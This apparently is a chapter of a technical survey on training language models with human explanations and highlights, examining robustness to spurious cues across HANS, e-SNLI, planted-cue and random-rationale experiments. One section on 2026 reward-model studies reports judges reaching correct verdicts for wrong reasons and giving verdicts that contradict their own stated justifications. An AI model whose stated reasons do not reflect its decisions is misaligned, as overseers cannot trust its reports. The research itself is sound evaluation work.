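Written explanations have not worked reliably better than highlighted words. With few training examples, models that learn to write explanations gain about one point on counterfactually revised inference pairs, but with many examples the gain often disappears. On HANS, some models improve and others get worse. The largest gains come from experiments where researchers planted a misleading cue in the training data.

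There was reason to expect written explanations to work better than highlights, because an annotator can write who did what to whom but can only mark words with a highlight.

### Two ways to train on explanations

In explain-then-predict, one model reads the text and writes an explanation, and a second model uses that explanation to predict the label. In self-rationalisation, a single model outputs both the label and the explanation. Both methods train a model to write explanations by predicting the next word, and neither trains an attribution.

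In self-rationalisation, it matters which part comes first. If *x* is the input, *y* the label and *r* the explanation, the model learns one of these two products:

label first: P(*y*, *r* | *x*) = P(*y* | *x*) × P(*r* | *x*, *y*)

explanation first: P(*r*, *y* | *x*) = P(*r* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *r*)

When the model writes the label first, the label's probability does not depend on the explanation that follows. For the swimming dog, the model outputs "contradiction" and then writes that a dog cannot swim and sleep at once. Training on explanations can still affect the label, because the same weights produce both. When the model writes the explanation first, it can also use the explanation as evidence for the label, and a bad explanation can mislead it.

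### Explain-then-predict on HANS

Yangqiaoyu Zhou and Chenhao Tan tested explain-then-predict in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They wrote explanation templates to match the HANS templates. One pair has the premise "The scientist was addressed by the psychotherapist" and the hypothesis "The psychotherapist addressed the scientist". Its explanation is that "addressed" is the active form of "was addressed by", so the two people swap places. If the premise doesn't establish whether the hypothesis is true, the explanation includes the phrase "we do not know".

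They split 118 templates into five groups and trained on four groups at a time, with between 1 and 16 examples per template, so the largest training sets had about 1,500 pairs. The test pairs used either familiar or held-out templates, and either familiar or new vocabulary. They built both the model that wrote explanations and the classifier on BERT. The classifier saw the pair and the explanation, while another classifier, used for comparison, saw only the pair.

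The generated explanations scored well on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. With 16 examples per template and familiar vocabulary, BLEU was above 90 on familiar templates and about 60 on new ones. However, the classifier with explanations was always less accurate than the one without, on both familiar and unfamiliar pairs. Training both models on e-SNLI beforehand improved accuracy on unfamiliar pairs, but the one with explanations was still less accurate.

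Zhou and Tan then looked for invented entities, meaning people or places that appear in neither sentence. When the test used new vocabulary, 99% of BERT's explanations contained one, compared with about 60% after training on e-SNLI. They also found that BERT often left out "we do not know" when the correct explanation contained it, especially on new templates.

Some of the published examples of explanations misdescribed the premise or contradicted themselves. For a premise about chaplains, a singer and an author, BERT generated an explanation about psychologists, a musician, strategists and illustrators. In another case, it generated a sentence stating both that a technician had encouraged a worker and that we do not know whether he had.

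Zhou and Tan also report that BERT never wrote "we do not know" when the correct explanation lacked the phrase. But their appendix lists eight generated explanations for entailed pairs, and six contain the phrase although none of the correct explanations do. BERT therefore also made the opposite error, which would push a classifier towards "non-entailment" on entailed pairs.

These errors cannot fully explain the lower accuracy. With familiar vocabulary and 16 examples per template, BERT invented almost no entities, but the classifier without explanations was still more accurate. The first model writes its explanation from the same pair that the classifier reads, so the explanation contains no new information about that pair. It can only make existing information easier to use, or add mistakes.

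Accuracy rose sharply when the classifier received the correct explanations at test time. This is weak evidence that it followed the reasoning, because "we do not know" occurs only in explanations of non-entailed pairs. A classifier could get many labels right from that phrase alone.

### Self-rationalisation and natural cues

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) ran the broadest test of self-rationalisation in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They trained over 700 models, using two sizes each of BART, T5 and GPT-2, ranging from 140 million to 774 million parameters. For natural language inference, they used between 1,000 and 100,000 SNLI pairs with e-SNLI explanations, and five seeds per setting.

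Their models output the label before the explanation. Each training pair appeared twice, once with only its label and once with both label and explanation, because early experiments without the label-only copies had produced worse results. The table shows the label-only models' percent accuracy, with the change due to self-rationalisation in brackets. A dash marks a change that was too small or uncertain for the researchers to label in their chart.

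| Model | Revised pairs, 1,000 examples | Revised pairs, 100,000 examples | HANS, 1,000 examples | HANS, 10,000 examples | HANS, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 57.8 (+1.0) | 73.1 (–) | 51.3 (+1.0) | 52.3 (−2.1) | 55.9 (−1.8) |
| BART-large | 71.2 (+1.8) | 79.1 (+0.6) | 50.2 (+0.4) | 53.3 (–) | 59.3 (+2.4) |
| T5-base | 63.4 (+1.5) | 77.1 (−1.2) | 55.2 (−4.6) | 52.9 (−2.8) | 54.8 (–) |
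| T5-large | 71.1 (+0.6) | 80.2 (–) | 51.5 (−1.1) | 54.9 (−2.3) | 63.5 (–) |
| GPT-2 medium | 48.8 (+0.8) | 70.5 (+0.9) | 52.7 (+1.4) | 55.6 (−1.2) | 55.3 (+1.5) |
| GPT-2 large | 52.0 (+1.3) | 73.4 (−0.6) | 54.0 (+2.1) | 54.5 (+2.3) | 55.3 (+3.4) |

Ross, Peters and Marasović conclude that self-rationalisation can help when training data is scarce and tends to hurt when there is more. The results on the revised pairs fit this fairly well. All six models improved when trained on 1,000 examples, but only two clearly improved with 100,000.

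The HANS results do not fit this pattern. GPT-2 large improved at all six training sizes, and improved most with 100,000 examples. T5-base's performance fell most with the fewest examples. The choice of model mattered more than the amount of data. The researchers suggest that the T5 models may differ because of how they were pretrained, but have no explanation for why that would matter.

These HANS figures are overall scores, so they have the same weakness as the BERT result from attention supervision. T5-base fell from 55.2% to 50.6%, which is close to what a model gets by answering "entailment" every time. GPT-2 large could have improved by relying less on shortcuts or by answering "entailment" less often. One lucky seed is unlikely to explain its gains, since they recur at every training size.

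#### Pairs on which the cues mislead

The researchers also picked out SNLI test pairs on which the usual cues point to the wrong label. To find the cues, they searched the training data for words that occur with one label more often than chance would explain. They treated high word overlap, where at least 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, as another possible cue. This gave 3,496 cues, including "sleeping" for contradiction and high overlap for entailment. A test pair counted as hard if it contained such cues and they all pointed to wrong labels.

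With 1,000 training examples, self-rationalisation raised accuracy on the hard pairs by 3.6 points for both GPT-2 models and by 2.0 points for BART-large. With 10,000 examples, it lowered BART-base's accuracy by 4.5 points, from 71.1%, and with 50,000 it lowered GPT-2 large's accuracy by 2.0 points. The hard set has only 333 pairs, so one point is about three pairs.

The results on these hard pairs support the claim that explanations can make models rely more on natural cues, and they support it more strongly than the HANS results do. Ross, Peters and Marasović do not show why this happens, but one possible reason is that the explanations repeat the cues. An explanation of why the swimming dog contradicts the hypothesis will probably contain "sleeping", and learning to write that word after "contradiction" could strengthen the link between them.

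#### Does the content of the explanation matter?

To test whether any extra text would have helped, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that each pair came with another pair's explanation. This table shows the changes for BART-large with 1,000 examples, in percentage points with standard errors.

| Test | Correct explanations | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI test | +1.05 ± 0.21 | −0.59 ± 0.37 |
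| Revised pairs | +1.75 ± 0.34 | −2.11 ± 0.45 |
| Hard pairs | +2.04 ± 0.91 | −2.51 ± 1.60 |
| HANS | +0.44 ± 0.19 | +0.86 ± 0.52 |

On the revised pairs, correct explanations did almost four points better than shuffled ones, so the small gain from correct explanations is not just an effect of having more text to predict. This is better evidence than most highlight studies offer, but part of the gap exists because shuffled explanations hurt performance. On HANS, shuffled explanations did at least as well as correct ones, so there is no sign that BART-large learned anything relevant to HANS from the content of the human-written explanations.

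The kind of explanation also mattered on multiple-choice questions that require common sense. With 1,000 examples, explaining why the right answer is right raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points. Explaining why the other answers are wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, and combining the two lowered it by 2.3. Cutting the longer explanations to the maximum length of the shorter ones did not remove the harm.

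#### Do the two edited tests agree?

Across models and training sizes, changes on the revised pairs and changes on HANS had a correlation of only 0.27, which means they shared about 7% of their variance. A researcher who used only one of these tests could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same model than one who used only the other.

Changes on the revised pairs correlated with changes on the ordinary SNLI test at 0.71, so the two share about half of their variance. Much of the effect of explanations on the revised pairs therefore goes along with their effect on ordinary accuracy. The correlation was lower for HANS, at 0.56.

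### Planted cues

Explanations helped much more in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (2023). Ludan, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 Davinci, a model with 175 billion parameters, to write an explanation before the answer.

The researchers selected the 1,000 examples in each training set so that a cue appeared in every example with one label and in none with the other. In one condition, every entailed pair was long and every non-entailed pair was short. The other cues were a present-tense verb, a plural noun, and membership in a computer-generated cluster of similar texts. In the 500 test examples, the cue was no longer tied to the label in this way.

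The four tasks were e-SNLI with two labels, checking factual claims (CREAK), choosing the more sensible of two sentences (ComVE) and recognising offensive posts (SBIC). The accuracies below are percentages, and those with a planted cue are averaged over the four cues.

| Dataset | No planted cue: labels only | No planted cue: explanations | Planted cue: labels only | Planted cue: explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
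| e-SNLI | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| CREAK | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 |
| SBIC | 79.0 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 70.8 |
| ComVE | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 |

On e-SNLI, the planted cues lowered the label-only model's accuracy by 20 points but lowered the accuracy of the model with explanations by only 5. With the cues present, explanations raised accuracy by 13 points, about ten times what the smaller models gained on revised pairs. On ComVE, the cues had little effect on either model's accuracy. Without a planted cue, explanations lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets.

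Ludan and colleagues also measured how closely the predictions followed the cue, using a correlation that is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they always match. On e-SNLI, the average correlation fell from 0.49 without explanations to 0.18 with them. This is more direct evidence of reduced reliance on the cue than accuracy alone. Explanations did not fully protect the models, however. With text length as the cue, they raised accuracy on SBIC only from 50.4% to 53.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

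Some of the paper's averages are wrong. The gain in robustness on CREAK is 9.1 points in the abstract and the table, but 11.3 in the text. For SBIC with explanations, the paper reports an average correlation with the cue of 0.161, but the correlations for the four listed cues average 0.287, so the reduction on SBIC is about 0.08, not 0.20. Neither error affects the e-SNLI result.

#### Why planted cues are easier to overcome

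If a cue is planted so that, for example, every entailed training pair is long and every other pair is short, a model can fit the labels either by judging entailment or by measuring length. Only the explanations provide evidence that length is not the reason for the label. Natural cues have exceptions. Some SNLI pairs with "sleeping" are entailed, so the labels alone already penalize a model for relying entirely on that word, and explanations have less to add.

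People also don't mention sentence length or plural nouns when they explain an answer, so an explanation discourages the model from using those cues. People do mention "sleeping", which, like word overlap, can affect the correct label, so a model must learn to combine both with other evidence and can't safely ignore them as it can length.

GPT-3 Davinci is also more than 200 times as large as the largest model that Ross, Peters and Marasović trained, and both studies found larger benefits for larger models of the same family. Unlike those models, GPT-3 wrote the explanation before the answer. It is therefore unclear how much of the larger gain comes from the planted cues, model size or the order of the output.

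### Explanations in a prompt

Large language models can also use explanations without any training, if the solved examples in the prompt include them. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave five models eight examples from e-SNLI and tested the models on HANS and other datasets. The prompts had either no explanations, human explanations, or explanations that ChatGPT wrote after seeing one human explanation for each label. The table shows percent accuracy on HANS, averaged over four runs.

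| Model | No explanations | Human explanations | ChatGPT explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54.0 | 56.0 | 58.2 |
| Zephyr 7B | 71.0 | 64.3 | 77.4 |
| Vicuna 30B | 69.4 | 62.9 | 74.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.7 | 65.2 | 73.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72.4 | 71.0 | 76.0 |

Human explanations raised accuracy on SNLI for all five models but lowered it on HANS for four of them, so the gains on familiar pairs did not carry over to pairs where overlap shortcuts fail. ChatGPT's explanations helped every model on HANS when ChatGPT was given human examples, but helped only Zephyr when it was not. The benefit therefore depends partly on how the explanations are written.

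Three of four human judges preferred ChatGPT's explanations to the crowdworkers'. Mistakes in e-SNLI may be part of the reason, although He and colleagues did not isolate the cause. All five models are now several generations old, and the HANS scores are again not broken down by label.

### Reward models that justify their verdicts

By 2026, researchers were applying the same idea to reward models, which evaluate the output of other language models during training. A generative reward model reads a request and two responses, writes a justification, and then chooses the better response. Training usually rewards only the correct choice, so the model can learn to choose correctly for a bad reason.

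In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's justifications with human ones. They had GPT-5 break each human justification into separate reasons. Another language model then matched these with the judge's reasons, using each reason at most once. Their metric, rationale consistency, is the average share of the human reasons that the judge also gave.

In one example, the request was for short advertisements for a game called "Tips". People gave four reasons for their judgement, including that one response left out the name and exceeded the length limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both reached the same verdict as people, but o3 gave three of the four reasons, while o3-mini gave none and praised features such as emoji.

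The researchers then trained two Qwen3 models with a reward that equals a score for the reasons if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The table compares this with training on verdicts alone, giving percentages for two sets of difficult comparisons.

| Model | RM-Bench: verdicts only | RM-Bench: verdicts and reasons | JudgeBench: verdicts only | JudgeBench: verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
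| Qwen3-14B | 83.6 | 86.7 | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9 | 87.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

Rationale consistency rose from 25% before training to 37% with the combined reward, but fell to 21% when training rewarded only verdicts. These results show that rewarding human-like reasons can improve verdicts. But Wang and colleagues did not edit the evidence, so they did not test whether the verdict or the justification would change in response. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own justification. A judge can therefore learn to state the reasons people give without basing its verdict on them.

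#### Editing the evidence

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, edited the evidence. Their method, DeCert, needs no human justifications. It scores each justification on whether its claims are sound, whether they cover the important differences between the responses, and whether they support the verdict. The total is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a high score on one cannot fully make up for a low score on another.

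One comparison concerned how many hours light takes to travel a certain distance. Response A correctly gave about 6.62 hours, while response B gave five minutes because of a conversion error. Two sampled justifications both chose A. One identified the error and scored 0.981. The other called B's conclusion factually correct and chose A mainly for its presentation. It scored 0.488, the geometric mean of 0.232 for soundness, 0.5 for coverage and 1 for support. Training on such pairs teaches the model to prefer the better justification even though the verdicts are the same.

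For the edited test, Sun and colleagues minimally edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important strength or flaw. They measured how often the justification's assessment of that point changed to match the edit, and how often it still contained a claim that was no longer true.

| Model | Updated: before | Updated: after | Outdated claim: before | Outdated claim: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
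| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.5% | 88.9% | 34.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 93.4% | 30.5% | 7.3% |

For Qwen before DeCert training, the two rates add up to 117.7%. If both were measured on the same pairs, at least 17.7% of the justifications updated the assessment but also repeated an outdated claim. An updated sentence therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the justification took the edit into account.

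This test measures only whether the explanation changed. Sun and colleagues do not report how often the verdict changed after these edits. Not every edit should change the verdict, because a response can gain a flaw and still be the better one. The test is closer to a contrast set than a comparison with human reasons is, but it leaves out the prediction, which a contrast set scores.

They did test verdicts on a different edit, swapping the order of the two responses, which preserves the label because the better response stays the same. DeCert raised the share of pairs for which Qwen chose the same response in both orders from 67.9% to 81.4%. The share it judged correctly in both orders rose from 53.6% to 62.9%. By subtraction, the share it judged wrongly in both orders rose from 14.3% to 18.5%, which accounts for almost a third of the gain in agreement. For Llama, that share fell slightly,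 from 16.0% to 14.2%.

Swapping the order of the responses tests whether a judge ignores their order, but not whether it relies on the evidence it cites. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that the justifications reflect how the model decides. In the example about light, one could move the conversion error from response B to response A and check whether the judge now chooses B. A judge that cites the error in its new justification but still chooses A would fail this test, even though it would pass Sun and colleagues' test of updated explanations.

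## Would random highlights give the same gains?

Supervising BERT's attention with random words has often raised its scores on film reviews about as much as supervising it with human highlights. But in a much larger experiment on natural language inference, BERT did worse with shuffled highlights than with none. Human highlights also did better than random words in some tests with a planted misleading cue, although those tests used only three seeds per method.

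An explanation loss may raise scores simply by regularising the model, whichever words are highlighted. A random-rationale control keeps the penalty but swaps the human-highlighted words for random ones. If the control raises scores as much as human highlights do, the choice of words cannot explain the gain.

### Ways to build the control

The table shows possible attention targets for "Spielberg made a great film", where the annotator marked "great film".

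| Target | Spielberg | made | a | great | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human highlights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shuffled (one possibility) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Random unmarked words (one possibility) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flipped highlights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Even attention | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A shuffled target can still contain correct words. Seven of the ten ways to place two marks on five words include "great", "film" or both. A target made only of unmarked words never includes correct words, so it steers the model away from the reasons. Flipped highlights do this too, but in a long review with few highlights they are almost the same as even attention.

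If human highlights do better than a control, either the human highlights helped or the control's highlights hurt performance. Researchers therefore need a model trained on labels alone, to see whether the control performs worse than that model.

Shrestha and colleagues used such controls on models that answer questions about images, and found that random regions worked as well as human-chosen ones. Even when they inverted the human importance scores or drew new random regions in every pass through the data, test accuracy stayed between 48.0% and 49.2% for two training methods. Any two versions of the same method were both right or both wrong on 89% to 97% of questions, compared with 81% to 86% for a version and the ordinary model. On a dataset with the same distribution of answers in training and testing, human regions lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%, as one would expect if the methods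 mainly weakened the model's learned preference for common answers. Even with human regions, only 30% of one method's correct answers and 20% of the other's depended most on a region that people considered relevant. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, object that the image features often lack the relevant information, and report that such methods can work much better when the evaluation corrects for this.

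### Random tokens on ordinary texts

In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison for text. They fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa to classify film reviews, hate speech and stance (whether a text is for or against something). They supervised attention from the classification token in the last layer, averaged over heads. Their five losses were squared error, absolute error, KL divergence, order loss and attention mass, which penalises all attention on unmarked tokens.

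The control for each text used as many random tokens as there were highlighted ones, taken from the unhighlighted tokens where possible. An average SST snippet has 22 tokens, 10 of them highlighted, so the control used about 10 of the other 12. An average IMDb review has 489 tokens, 33 of them highlighted, so the control used about 7% of the unhighlighted tokens.

They also tuned λ more thoroughly than earlier studies had. They first scaled each explanation loss to equal the task loss in an untrained model, then tried 20 combinations of learning rate and λ and kept the one with the best validation score. For BERT on the full SST data, the chosen λ ranged from 0.15 for squared error to 63 for order loss.

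The table shows BERT's macro F1 on sentiment, averaged over the five losses. Each underlying score is itself an average over three seeds.

| Training texts | Same source: labels only | Same source: human | Same source: random | Yelp: labels only | Yelp: human | Yelp: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from IMDb | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 1,472 from IMDb | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
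| 500 from SST | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 6,541 from SST | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

With 500 IMDb reviews, human highlights raised the Yelp score by 23 points and random tokens by 21. With all the IMDb reviews, neither made much difference. With 500 SST snippets, random tokens did better than human highlights on Yelp for all five losses.

The IMDb results are weaker evidence than they look, because training on human highlights and training on random tokens had nearly the same effect on attention. Herrewijnen and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave a highlighted token more attention than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. With 500 IMDb reviews, this probability averaged 0.61 after training on human highlights and 0.59 after training on random tokens.

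The way they built the target may explain this. They applied a softmax to the zeros and ones, which gives each marked token *e*, or about 2.72, times the attention of an unmarked one. For an average IMDb review, the share of attention that the target assigns to the highlights is

33 × 2.72 / (33 × 2.72 + 456) = 16%.

The other 84% of the attention goes to unmarked tokens, and the human and random targets overlap on about 90% of the total. A model could come close to both targets by spreading its attention almost evenly.

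The SST results are more informative because the snippets are short, so the highlights receive about 69% of the target attention. With all 6,541 snippets, agreement between attention and highlights averaged 0.79 after training on human highlights and 0.54 after training on random tokens. The models attended to very different words, but their F1 scores differed by only one or two points.

#### Weak baselines and small training sets

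Herrewijnen and colleagues report that attention supervision helps most when training data is scarce, but some of the models trained without it had barely learned the task. When the ordinary BERT was trained on 500 IMDb reviews and tested on data from the same source, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 over three runs, so at least one run probably went badly.

The search for settings also produced an oddly low learning rate, 0.0000001, for ordinary BERT on 100 SST snippets. The rates that worked best in preliminary tests in *BERT, but Better* (Pieke, 2023), a master's thesis from the same university, were at least a hundred times higher. Training on 100 snippets took only about 35 updates, so this model could hardly change. Its F1 was 0.55, while attention mass reached 0.72 with human highlights and 0.73 with random tokens. The learning rate for attention mass was 400 times as high,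 which may explain the gain without any contribution from the explanation loss.

Pieke trained BERT on 1,200 IMDb reviews with six seeds and used flipped highlights as a control. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Training | IMDb | Yelp | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 82.8 | 95.0 | 65.0 |
| Human highlights | 84.6 | 96.0 | 65.6 |
| Flipped highlights | 86.0 | 95.1 | 63.8 |

On IMDb, training BERT to ignore the highlighted words worked at least as well as training it to focus on them. On Yelp, human highlights were 0.9 points better than flipped ones, about 2.5 times the standard error. On the beer reviews, human highlights gave higher accuracy, but flipped highlights gave a slightly higher F1 (0.696 compared with 0.689). The content of the highlights may therefore have helped a little on new data, though a one-point gain leaves most of the errors in place.

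#### Hate speech, stance and even attention

Hate speech is the clearest exception to the pattern of random tokens working as well as human highlights. When trained on 500 posts with KL divergence, DeBERTa had an F1 of 0.71 with human highlights, 0.45 with random tokens and 0.39 without rationale supervision. This advantage did not carry over to other sources. On Ethos, a set of comments from Reddit and YouTube, F1 was 0.30 with human highlights, 0.34 with random tokens and 0.39 without rationale supervision. With all 14,102 training posts, the advantage nearly disappeared on the original source too, where F1 was 0.72 with human highlights and 0.71 with random tokens.

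The stance results provide little evidence because the test set from the original source has only 21 texts, so each text accounts for almost five percentage points of accuracy.

Several published tables also appear to contain copying errors. In the results for DeBERTa models trained on SST or the stance data and tested on new sources, the human and random rows are identical in 33 of 35 settings, including the standard deviations. Separately trained models would almost never give identical results this often, so these rows are not evidence that random tokens work as well as human highlights. The table of BERT's hate speech scores on the original source repeats the SST table.

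Herrewijnen and colleagues also tried to make BERT spread its attention evenly. They used a loss based on entropy, which is highest when all tokens get equal attention. The results were close to those without supervision. However, the scaling factor they list for this loss is negative or rounds to zero in every case. A negative factor would reverse the loss and a factor near zero would nearly remove its effect, so it is unclear whether training encouraged BERT to spread its attention evenly.

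### Did the models use the highlighted words?

To check which tokens influenced the predictions, Herrewijnen and colleagues used SHAP, an attribution method that estimates a token's contribution from how predictions change when parts of the text are hidden. They applied it to up to 100 test texts per dataset and compared the scores with the human highlights. These are the results for BERT trained on all SST snippets with KL divergence:

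| Training | F1 | Attention agrees with highlights | SHAP agrees with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Human highlights | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Random tokens | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Training on human highlights moved the model's attention much closer to the marked words, but its SHAP attributions matched those words slightly less than before. This fits the concern that a model can attend to the right words without relying on them more. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) reports similar results with other attribution methods.

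Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that attention supervision acts like added noise and makes it harder for a model to memorise its training data, which would explain how random tokens could help without pointing to the reasons for a label. They tested this by shuffling the labels, so that a model could fit them only by memorising. Without attention supervision, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The models with attention supervision did not fit the shuffled labels, and their loss curves looked much the same whether the tokens were chosen by humans or at random.

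This shows that the penalty can slow memorisation, but the test could not have shown a benefit from human highlights. An annotator highlights "great film" because the review is positive. If shuffling makes the label negative, those words don't help predict it. With correct labels, human highlights might both slow memorisation and point to useful words.

### A planted punctuation cue

Herrewijnen and colleagues also edited a quarter, half or three quarters of a set of 500 IMDb reviews. They changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark in the positive reviews they edited, and every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark in the negative ones. A model could then classify the edited reviews by their punctuation alone.

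They tested each model on reviews with the same cue, on unaltered reviews, and on reviews with the cue reversed. In the reversed set, positive reviews had question marks and negative ones had exclamation marks, but the labels stayed the same. A model that follows the punctuation gets an F1 near 0 on the reversed reviews, while guessing gives about 0.5. The table shows F1 on the reversed reviews.

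| Model and loss | Training reviews altered | Human | Random | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, squared error | 25% | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| BERT, squared error | 50% | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BERT, squared error | 75% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeBERTa, absolute error | 25% | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa, absolute error | 50% | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| DeBERTa, absolute error | 75% | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
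| DeBERTa, order loss | 25% | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa, order loss | 75% | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

Human highlights reduced reliance on the punctuation in several settings where random highlights had little effect. The random highlights never included exclamation or question marks, so the advantage of human highlights cannot come only from leaving out the punctuation. They must have helped by pointing to the words that express the sentiment.

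The effect was still limited. With a quarter of the reviews altered, BERT scored well below chance even with human highlights, so it still followed the punctuation in most reviews. DeBERTa relied less on the punctuation from the start, and human highlights brought it clearly above chance only when a quarter of the reviews were altered.

The order loss result at 75% is misleading. DeBERTa's F1 was only 0.85 on reviews with the same cue, where the other losses reached at least 0.99, so some runs had probably failed to learn the task. Such failures can raise the score on reversed reviews, because a model that has learned nothing does better on them than one that follows the cue perfectly.

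Across both models, all five losses and all three shares, human highlights did better than random tokens on the reversed reviews in 16 of 30 comparisons, tied in 12 and did worse in 2. Three of the ties are for DeBERTa with squared error, where the human and random F1 scores are identical on every test set. These identical scores may be another copying error.

With three seeds, the individual differences are uncertain, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any one row. For DeBERTa with absolute error and a quarter of the reviews altered, the standard deviations were 0.24 with human highlights and 0.34 with random tokens. The standard error of the difference is √((0.24² + 0.34²)/3) = 0.24, which is larger than the difference of 0.21. This calculation may be wrong, because the standard deviations listed for human highlights are the same for all three shares of altered reviews.

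BERT's results on unaltered reviews show a larger benefit. When it was trained with squared error and three quarters of the training reviews were altered, its F1 was 0.83 with human highlights, 0.57 with random tokens and 0.55 with labels only. With human highlights, BERT had learned to recognise sentiment when the punctuation cue was absent, but its score of 0.01 on reversed reviews means that the cue still determined almost every prediction when it was present. In the linear example, this corresponds to a model that gives sentiment more weight than before, but still less than punctuation.

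SHAP did not detect this improvement. Its agreement with the human highlights was 0.55 for the model with an F1 of 0.83 and 0.54 for the model with an F1 of 0.55. The unchanged SHAP scores on ordinary data are therefore weak evidence that the models' reliance on words stayed the same.

Herrewijnen and colleagues altered half of the training reviews and varied λ. Higher values improved performance on the reversed reviews when the target highlights came from people. A λ that suits ordinary test data may be too small to overcome a strong cue.

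### Shuffled highlights in natural language inference

Stacey and colleagues made small gains on SNLI and MNLI with their supervised BERT. To check whether the penalty alone could have produced these gains, they shuffled the attention target separately within the premise and the hypothesis. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Training | SNLI test | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled target | 89.50 | 78.84 |
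| Labels only | 89.77 | 79.36 |
| Human target | 90.17 | 80.15 |

The shuffled target lowered accuracy by about a point on both parts of MNLI. Human explanations did better than this control on all four test sets, by 0.67 points on SNLI and 1.31 on SNLI-hard. Because the control hurt accuracy, these differences are larger than the gains over ordinary training and overstate what the human explanations added.

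Stacey and colleagues do not say how many seeds they used for the control. The significance levels they report for the main comparison imply that SNLI accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points between seeds, so the drop of 0.27 points is unlikely to be chance even if they ran the control only five times.

The control also bears on their suggestion that the gain on SNLI-hard comes from attending more to the premise. Shuffling within each sentence leaves the total attention assigned to the premise unchanged. If the shuffled model came close to its target, it also attended more to the premise, yet it did worse on SNLI-hard than the ordinary model. That would mean more attention to the premise isn't enough and that it matters which words receive it. This is an inference, because they give no attention shares for the shuffled model.

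They also report no HANS score for the control, so the 1.59-point gain on HANS could still come from the penalty, although the results on the other test sets make that less likely.

### Why the controls disagree

The amount of training data is one likely reason. Stacey and colleagues trained on 550,152 pairs, while the training sets in the other experiment ranged from 100 to 14,102 texts. A model can easily memorise 500 examples, so almost any penalty may help. With half a million examples, a penalty has less room to help, and a misleading target may only make the model worse. BERT's IMDb results fit this explanation, because both human and random tokens gave large gains at 500 reviews that almost disappeared at 1,472.

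The targets also differed. Stacey and colleagues assigned all attention to the marked words, whereas a softmax target would assign only about 48% to 5 marked words in a 20-word pair. A wrong target therefore misdirects the model much more in their version. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because random tokens also came close to human highlights with attention mass and order loss, which do not use the softmax values. After training on 500 IMDb reviews with attention mass, BERT scored 0.78 on Yelp with human highlights and 0.77 with random tokens. With order loss, the scores were 0.78 and 0.75.

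The effect of random highlights may also depend on the task. In a film review, many unmarked words express the reviewer's opinion, so a random highlight can include useful evidence. An inference pair has little redundant evidence, and attending to "camera" and "his" in the swimming dog example would miss the contradiction.

Finally, the choice of λ may have put the shuffled target at a disadvantage. Stacey and colleagues selected λ and the three attention heads by how well they worked with human explanations, and they do not mention a separate search for the control. At λ = 0, the shuffled target has no effect, so a control with its own tuned λ should do about as well as ordinary training or better. A score below that suggests that λ was too high for the control. Their result shows that a shuffled target does harm at a λ that suits human explanations, but it does not show how much a random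 penalty could gain with a well-tuned λ.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also list only one λ for each loss and training size, without separate values for human and random tokens. If they chose it using human highlights, their random-token control had a similar disadvantage, which would make its good results on SST more convincing.

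## Do the gains survive more seeds, and do they come from the highlighted words?

With 15 seeds per method, supervising a sentiment model's attention still raises its average score on unfamiliar reviews, but by at most about two points, and by 0.7 points on Yelp and IMDb. Attribution methods not used in training give little evidence that the model relies more on the highlighted words. A stricter form of supervision changes their results but makes the model less accurate.

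Most of this evidence comes from Ferreira, Titov and Aziz in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (preprint 2024, published 2025). Like Joshi and colleagues in ER-TEST, they trained BigBird-Base on SST with absolute error as the explanation loss. They then tested it on reviews from Yelp, IMDb, Amazon and Movies.

### Three seeds and 15 seeds
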